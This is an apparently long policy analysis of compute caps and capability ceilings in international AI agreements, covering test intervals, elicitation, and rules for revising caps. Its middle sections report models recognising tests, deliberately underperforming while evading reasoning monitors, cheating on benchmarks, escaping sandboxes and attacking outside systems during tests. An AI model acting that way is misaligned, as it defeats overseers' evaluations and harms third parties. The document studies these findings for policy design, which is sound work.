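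In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months to catch gains from later improvements. It aimed to set its warning line at one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

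The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that a model that fell just short of the warning line in one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. By then its effective compute would have grown fourfold, leaving a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, before it reached that level. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the fourfold increase takes about six months, and in the worst case the company would then have less than two months to respond, unless it slowed the training run.

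A rule like this works well when a training run is much larger than the one before, which is the cause of sudden jumps that testing on a calendar works worst for. A developer that increased effective compute sixteenfold in a single run would have to stop and test along the way. But the rule depends on the developer's own estimate of efficiency gains, and researchers' estimates range from 3× to 60× a year. If compute grew fivefold and efficiency tenfold in a year, the fourfold interval would pass in a little over four months. A company that assumed a threefold efficiency gain would test too late.

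It also misses improvements that use little training compute. The two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and AISI concludes that large jumps in capability don't always require a new release. A treaty would need to require tests after a set multiple of effective compute, after a set time and after any substantial further training.

Testers need a comparison as well as a margin. Raman and colleagues recommend judging an increase in risk against an appropriate base case. In the laboratory trial, the base case was a person with the internet but no AI. The choice affects the measured distance, because the same model adds less risk when compared with older AI models that everyone can already use. Parties should fix the base case at a specific date, because if it moves forward with each new release, every model can appear to add only a little while the total danger keeps growing.

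### Whether publishing the distance helps people close it

Publishing a model's distance from a prohibited capability can also show anyone who wants that capability how close it is. A hostile group could learn which model to steal or misuse, and a rival developer could learn that a difficult goal is within reach. A developer whose model is far below the ceiling could treat the gap as permission to go faster.

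In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think the risk of publishing measures of AI's general capabilities and the science behind them is manageable. They argue that most leading companies in the United States and China probably know the industry-wide figures already, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between rivals. They think the public interest in each company's progress towards automating its own research outweighs commercial secrecy. They would make an exception for details of new breakthroughs that foreign competitors lack, and they don't want the law to compel companies to publish these technical measures.

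Their argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because terrorists and criminals, unlike leading AI companies, don't already have the figures. How much an outsider gains depends on how detailed the results are. Knowing that a model completes 22 of 32 steps is little practical help, but a list of the ten steps it fails shows a developer what to train next and an attacker where to bring in a human expert. The test questions could be even more dangerous, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks.

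Reviewers could publish the total score and the margin, and give the results for each step only to cleared experts from each party. If the parties published nothing, a stocktake could only repeat the developer's statement that its model lacked the prohibited capability, until the developer reported that the model had it.

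## What distorts capability measurements

A published distance to a prohibited capability is only as reliable as the score used to calculate it. Two honest laboratories can get very different scores from the same model, and a tester who wants a low score can often get one without lying. A model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### How hard the testers try

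Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Part of it is giving the model enough time. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers gave models many more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
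| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains each have a spread of 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual token limits on the two software tests are already generous, which may be why raising them hardly helped. But HealthBench has a small usual limit and gained just as little, so reviewers couldn't correct old scores by adding a standard amount for time.

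Letting a model submit more than once raised its score by 11 per cent on FrontierMath and 71 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, scores doubled when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but rose by only 39 per cent when it didn't. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so a test with feedback better reflects the risk of hacking. Nobody can mark the answers to an open scientific question, so the same test would overstate what a user could achieve on one.

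Newer models usually reach higher scores when the token limit is large. The scores of all ten models that AISI ran on its hacking exercises were still rising at 50 million tokens. If an agreement fixed a low limit, reviewers could underestimate later models by more than earlier ones, and progress between two stocktakes would look slower than it was.

Tools can matter even more than time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites results for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 33 per cent of the problems on a software test with light elicitation and 62.2 per cent with thorough elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that such differences were much larger on certain tasks than the differences between versions of a model. For its original time-horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffolds for two models and less on the others.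 Part of the gap between two models' time horizons may therefore reflect how much tuning each received.

Current models show the same sensitivity. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 were its best with each set-up, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for other reasoning settings. These were as low as 17.5 per cent with the standard set-up but never below 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's own features. The runs with OpenAI's features cost $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard set-up. A laboratory without these features could have spent twice as much and still reported a far lower score.

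Testers also got different results on attacks against hardened systems, which were central to Astra's Critical designation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the OpenAI tests where Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, it had web access, up to 64 helper agents and, for the browser, 41 hours. Irregular tested different targets without public internet access, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a reviewer who had only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

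Safety training can hide ability too. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent if refusals count as failures and 90 per cent if they count as successes, which is consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, leaves out refused questions when it scores its own tests. Astra would score 86 per cent under that rule. The expert baseline was 80 per cent, so whether Astra is above or below it depends on the scoring rule. For its higher biological threshold, OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse such requests. Treaty reviewers would need that version too, because someone who stole the model could train the refusals away.

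Some errors make scores too high. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from a variable's name how many answers were correct. Cheating also caused the wide range in METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When a model recognises a test

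Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Evaluators have since found higher rates in finished models. The figures below, from OpenAI's system card, show how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

| Model | Setting | Rate |
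|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding work | 0.76% |

The last row shows that models occasionally suspect a test during real work. The rates also leave out cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. Such cases may be becoming more common, because Astra can do more without written reasoning. AISI put Astra's 50% time horizon on mathematics problems without such reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

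Apollo had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage in six simulated settings. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the time was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, goes further and says the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but Apollo's statement covers only its own tests. Apollo had earlier given the same recognition problem as a reason it could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, as Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

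A model that recognises it is being tested can distort tests of capability less than tests of behaviour, because it can behave well just for the test but can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. It can still hide an ability it has, and a capability ceiling could give it a reason to do so, since a high score might prevent its release.

Models have already underperformed for similar reasons in experiments. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals testers gave the model strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so these results show that it can do this under pressure, but not how often it would in an ordinary test.

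OpenAI measured the size of the effect by telling Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, software that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence that it can underperform deliberately, not that it intends to. The 16-point fall is not an upper limit, because a model that can hide some of its ability might hide more.

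### Who gains from a low score

Developers usually prefer high scores, but under a capability ceiling they prefer low ones, and a government that wanted to keep a national lead might too. Either could report low scores without falsifying anything. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a developer in Astra's position could report 17.5 per cent by choosing the standard set-up and a low reasoning setting.

Parties could weaken this incentive by following Epoch AI and counting a model's highest valid score, whoever obtains it. A developer would then gain little from a half-hearted test, because a rival's testers might get a higher score. Reviewers would have to check the transcripts for cheating and repeat the test on new questions, since leaked questions or a lucky run can also produce a high score. AISI's researchers recommend reporting performance across a range of token limits, which would make it harder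 for a developer to pick a convenient one. The main obstacle is that rival testers would need access to the model, preferably in a version that doesn't refuse requests, and most governments would consider that a security risk.

Independent researchers with ordinary access aren't an adequate substitute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that an audit of 4,766 evaluation papers found a median gap of 10.85 points on Epoch's index, or about nine months of progress, between the published work and the frontier at the time. Academics have no obvious reason to want low scores, and *Frontier Lag* lists publication delays, limited access and reporting practices among the possible causes of the gap.

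In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. But pre-release tests are often rushed. For example, AISI ran out of time to test how well monitors would work on Astra when it acts as an agent.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR could publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without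 revealing what they cover.

Evaluators with this access could compare the score a company files with the scores its staff see, which would make it much harder for the company to report a weak result while knowing of a stronger one. But METR still has no access to model architecture, and if that includes the parameter count, METR couldn't use the simplest formula for training compute.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, though Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that the arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of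 evaluators argued in an open letter that firms in this role shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

The companies also choose who reviews them. Before the METR agreement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a stocktake, a foreign government would have little reason to trust a finding of compliance from an evaluator that the developer chose and could censor.

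### Tests that come late or cause harm

Rodriguez notes that by the time testers can measure a model's capability, hackers could steal the model, or it might try to escape if it were capable enough. In 2026 the tests themselves also caused harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. Tom's Guide reports that in separate tests, Claude models got out of supposedly sealed environments and entered outside organisations' real systems.

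OpenAI linked the Hugging Face break-in to difficult problems in ExploitGym, and it tested Astra on an updated, offline version of the benchmark. AISI instead had other AI models simulate the network, so Astra couldn't reach anything real. The simulations gave Astra a hard hacking exercise and what appeared to be accidental internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

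Testing a model on a simulated network is safer than using a real one, but the model can more easily recognise that it is being tested. Astra often considered that the network might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacked only because it had identified the network as simulated, the result overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

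To elicit a model's full capabilities, testers remove its safeguards, give it good tools and let it run for a long time. These conditions also make an escape more damaging, so a treaty that required such tests would need rules on containment and on who is liable when a test damages an outsider's systems.

### Comparison with errors in counting compute

Reviewers can compare these errors with errors in compute by converting them into effective compute with the formula behind Epoch's index. The table below uses slopes from 0.08 to 0.21, which are the values for WeirdML and ARC-AGI. It assumes that the index rises 14 points a year and that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. The actual slopes of these tests may differ, so the results are only a rough guide.

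| Source of the difference | Change in score | Months of progress | Factor in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger token limit | 40% to 52% (assumed starting point) | 2 to 5 | 1.6 to 3 |
| Light or thorough elicitation | 33% to 62% | 5 to 13 | 3 to 18 |
| Refusals as failures or successes | 63% to 90% | 7 to 18 | 5 to 54 |
| Deliberate under-performance on instruction | 85% to 69% | 4 to 10 | 2 to 9 |

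By comparison, if two honest developers used the European counting rules for identical training runs, their compute counts could differ by a factor of at most about 1.9. Disputes over which operations belong to a model can produce larger gaps, but the parties can settle those with a rule. They can also set rules for token limits, tools and refusals, which would remove much of the difference in the first three rows. No rule would remove the difference in the fourth row, because reviewers can't correct for under-performance they don't detect.

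The compute count is therefore the more precise measurement, but it measures only compute. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3× to 60×, so after one year, reviewers who knew a run's exact size could still be uncertain about its effective compute by a factor of 20. That uncertainty is as large as most of the errors in the table, and it would grow every year until someone tested the models.

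## Rules for revising a cap or ceiling between reviews

A compute cap needs a rule for changing it between reviews, because the effective compute it permits grows every year. In an invented agreement, Arden, Brell and Corso ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from January 2027 and plan their first review for January 2032. They want developers at the cap to achieve no more than they could have with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. If efficiency triples every year, an unchanged cap would permit 243 times as much effective compute by the review.

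The review may also start late. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that new climate pledges under the Paris Agreement were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted theirs by September. At a growth rate of 3× a year, a seven-month delay would nearly double what the cap permits.

### Revision by decision

The simplest rule gives someone the power to change the number. For example, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of the quick revision it advocates, because the amendment doesn't need the full approval of Parliament.

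MIRI's draft agreement lets the Director-General of its technical body change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the approval of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. A review conference meets every three years, and Scher and colleagues think even that interval may be too long.

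Someone might need emergency powers to lower a cap between reviews because algorithms can improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress, and the next such invention could come with little warning. Suppose researchers in Brell publish a method that saves as much compute in March 2028. Under MIRI's procedure, the Director-General could lower the cap that day from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. But if Arden has a seat on the council and vetoes the change, the cap returns to 10²⁴ FLOP in April and permits about seven times as much effective compute as it did in February.

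A compute cap gets weaker if nobody revises it, so when changes require consensus, a government that wants a looser cap can veto reductions instead of proposing an increase. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from pressure to relax its thresholds, which would be true if the cap stayed equally strict without revision.

Another proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, takes away the veto. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If its council of 15 states can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to lower or raise the cap. The weakness is that the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, could both lose the vote and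 then ignore the result.

### A reduction written into the agreement

The parties could avoid repeated votes by agreeing on a schedule at the start. If they assume that efficiency improves by a factor *a* each year, the cap after *t* years is

10²⁴ / *a*ᵗ

and if efficiency really improves by a factor *g*, the effective compute it permits is

10²⁴ × (*g* / *a*)ᵗ

The schedule works perfectly if *a* equals *g*. The table shows what happens if the parties assume 6× and the true rate is 3×.

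| January | Scheduled cap (FLOP) | Cap that would keep its meaning (FLOP) | Too strict by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 2× |
| 2029 | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4× |
| 2030 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²² | 8× |
| 2031 | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²² | 16× |
| 2032 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 32× |

By the time of the review, a single H100 running at half its peak speed would need only three days to exceed the scheduled cap. The opposite mistake, assuming 3× when the true rate is 6×, would leave the cap 32 times too high.

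Setting a cap too loose is more serious than setting it too strict by the same amount. If a cap is too strict, people go without some useful models until the parties raise it. If it is too loose, someone may train a dangerous model, and the parties can't undo that by lowering the cap. Barnett points out that a state could delete such a model and still be unable to prove to others that no copies remained. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

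This is a reason to assume a high rate and correct it later. In January 2029, for example, the parties could conclude that the true rate was 3× and raise the cap from 2.8 × 10²² to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. But published estimates run from 3× to 60× a year, so a government that wanted a higher cap could nearly always find a study to support it. A schedule is also based on steady progress, so it would not account for a sudden sevenfold gain like the one in Brell.

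Inspectors would also have to monitor ever smaller clusters to keep up with the schedule. If the limit for unmonitored sites starts at 16 H100s and falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops below a single chip during the third year, or during the second if it falls by a factor of 6.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

A threshold can also follow the frontier automatically, usually to limit the regulator's workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 165 released models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306), up from about 30 in April 2025. It forecasts 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148), up from two.

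The forecast projects that the computing the world uses for AI will grow about 4.1× a year, and assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go to training models for release. It then divides that share among large and small models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The forecast may be too low because its database covers only notable models. The data also predate reasoning models.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with an interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that steady count, whereas a fixed threshold would capture a growing number of models each year.

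The rule selects models by rank, but a model can fall in rank without becoming any less dangerous. Suppose the largest run in January 2027 uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest runs grow fivefold a year. By the middle of 2028, a run of that size would be less than a tenth the size of the largest and would no longer count. A developer who repeated the original run in January 2029 would face no extra scrutiny, even though efficiency gains of 3× a year would give the new model nine times the effective compute of the original.

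A relative rule makes even less sense as a prohibition. In 2027 Arden, Brell and Corso could define their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP as one five-hundredth of the world's largest run. If developers in other countries kept increasing their runs fivefold a year, the cap would rise to 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2032. If every country joined and obeyed, a cap based on the largest run in history would never change, while one based on the largest run of the past year would fall 500-fold every year until it banned almost all training.

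### Calibrating the cap with capability tests

Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep compute as the limit that governments enforce and use capability tests to decide where to set it. They don't think tests can be the limit, because nobody can write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. Tests of broad ability could still show how much a given amount of compute now achieves. When a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed, an expert panel would adjust the limit.

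Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would do something similar by testing models from declared training runs. In the invented agreement, testers could record the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2027. If a model trained with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP gets the same score two years later, the parties lower the cap to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP without forecasting anything.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. A margin of 3× would lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Even this margin may be too small, since the difference between light and thorough elicitation can equal 3× to 18× in effective compute.

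Reviewers should also wait for results from several models. Ho and colleagues' comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests that a rule based on single models would have cut the cap fivefold in a month. Testers would need to retest old models as well. Scher and colleagues point out that new ways of prompting can make an old model much better at a task.

The hardest problem is that developers would supply the evidence for a lower cap. If a company finds a more efficient method and honestly tests the resulting model, it reduces the compute it may use next time, so it has an incentive to hide the method or submit a weak result. MIRI's draft would partly prevent this by having inspectors review the training code for any run above 10²² FLOP and allow only approved techniques.

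The table compares what each rule would permit in January 2032, measured in the FLOP a developer would have needed in 2027.

| Rule | If efficiency improves 3× a year | If it improves 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Scheduled reduction of 3× a year | 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Scheduled reduction of 6× a year | 3.1 × 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| One five-hundredth of the largest run, growing 5× a year | 7.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10³¹ |
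| Calibration with test results that are a year old | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |

Calibration is never exactly right in this comparison because the results are out of date, but its error doesn't build up from year to year, which is a large advantage when nobody knows the true rate. The figures assume accurate tests and no safety margin.

### Why triggers rise and caps must fall

*Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons to raise or lower a legal compute threshold. Regulators might lower it because efficiency gains make smaller runs more capable, or because more people are willing and able to misuse AI. They might raise it if models above the threshold turn out to be harmless, or if society gets better at coping with attacks. Cheaper computing also brings smaller companies over the threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive.

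In practice, most of the pressure on a trigger is to raise it. Companies just above the threshold have reason to object to the paperwork, and the regulator has reason to agree because it has too many files to read. American officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS limit on computer exports for similar reasons. But the limit in a prohibition has to be lowered to keep the same models out of reach.

An agreement with both kinds of threshold should therefore let them move separately. If Arden's law defined its reporting line as one hundredth of the cap, raising the line to help small companies would also raise the cap. MIRI's draft avoids this by listing the two numbers separately, with declarations required from 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴.

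The cap and the reporting line still affect each other, because the technical body gets most of its test models from training runs between them. At the start, the cap is 100 times the reporting line. If the parties cut the cap to 10²³ and raised the reporting line to 3 × 10²², the cap would be only about three times the reporting line, and testers would have few models from which to judge how fast efficiency was improving.

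### Conditions for relaxing or ending a limit

A prohibition may also need a way to end. Finke studied arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. He then graded the accuracy of seven possible arrangements for relaxing or ending an AI compute cap, meaning how well each reflects whether the risks have fallen.

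| Arrangement | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom of action | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
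| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body writes | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of Finke's grades look generous. He rates the absence of incidents as easy to verify, but also notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and an incident-free period under the cap would be weak evidence of what might happen without it.

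Progress in preparedness is the only arrangement he rates as highly accurate, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one experiment he describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties had made the first result their condition for relaxing the cap, they would have relaxed it because of a defence that later failed.

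Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In the invented case, the deadline would fall at the first review, and Arden could end the cap by refusing to agree. MIRI's draft has no end date, so the cap stays until the council decides otherwise. Scher and colleagues suggest the council might wait for a years-long record of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and for strong controls on misuse.

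The drafts also differ on how quickly a state may leave. Finke proposes four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. The longer period protects other states from the one leaving, which must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

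Finke expects the parties to relax a cap in gradual steps. They should express each step in effective compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year from 2027. If the parties never adjusted the cap for those gains and then raised it tenfold in 2032, developers would have 2,430 times as much effective compute as in 2027.

Finke thinks a capability ceiling might not need conditions for relaxing it, because it targets the risk directly. But Amodei and OpenAI want ceilings that rise as safeguards or monitoring improve, so their proposals would need a similar procedure and someone to run it.

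### Who decides when the measurements conflict

In January 2029 the technical body in the invented agreement might have three measurements of how much efficiency has improved since 2027.

| Measurement | Improvement in two years | Cap that would keep its meaning (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 4× | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| General capability index | 9× | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Cyber tests | 36× | 2.8 × 10²² |

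If the body used the middle value, one faulty test couldn't move the cap very far, but the parties might ignore a real jump in hacking ability. If it always used the strictest value, measurement errors would tend to push the cap too low. Leaving the choice to governments would give Arden, whose companies are ahead and supply much of the data, a reason to argue for the loss figure.

Finke warns that governments and an expert council may give different weight to risks such as mass unemployment and AI systems escaping human control, and that governments would see a binding expert verdict as a loss of sovereignty. These concerns apply mainly to raising the cap above its original level, because the parties then have to decide how much risk to accept. Working out what number matches the original level is a technical question that experts can answer without making that decision.

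The parties could therefore use different procedures for the two decisions. The technical body would lower the cap to offset efficiency gains, using a method the parties chose in advance, and each reduction would stand unless the whole council voted to reverse it. Raising the permitted level of effective compute would require consensus. If the body wrongly relied on the cyber tests in this example, developers would be allowed only a quarter of the compute they should have until the council corrected the mistake. But no single government could weaken the cap by vetoing reductions.
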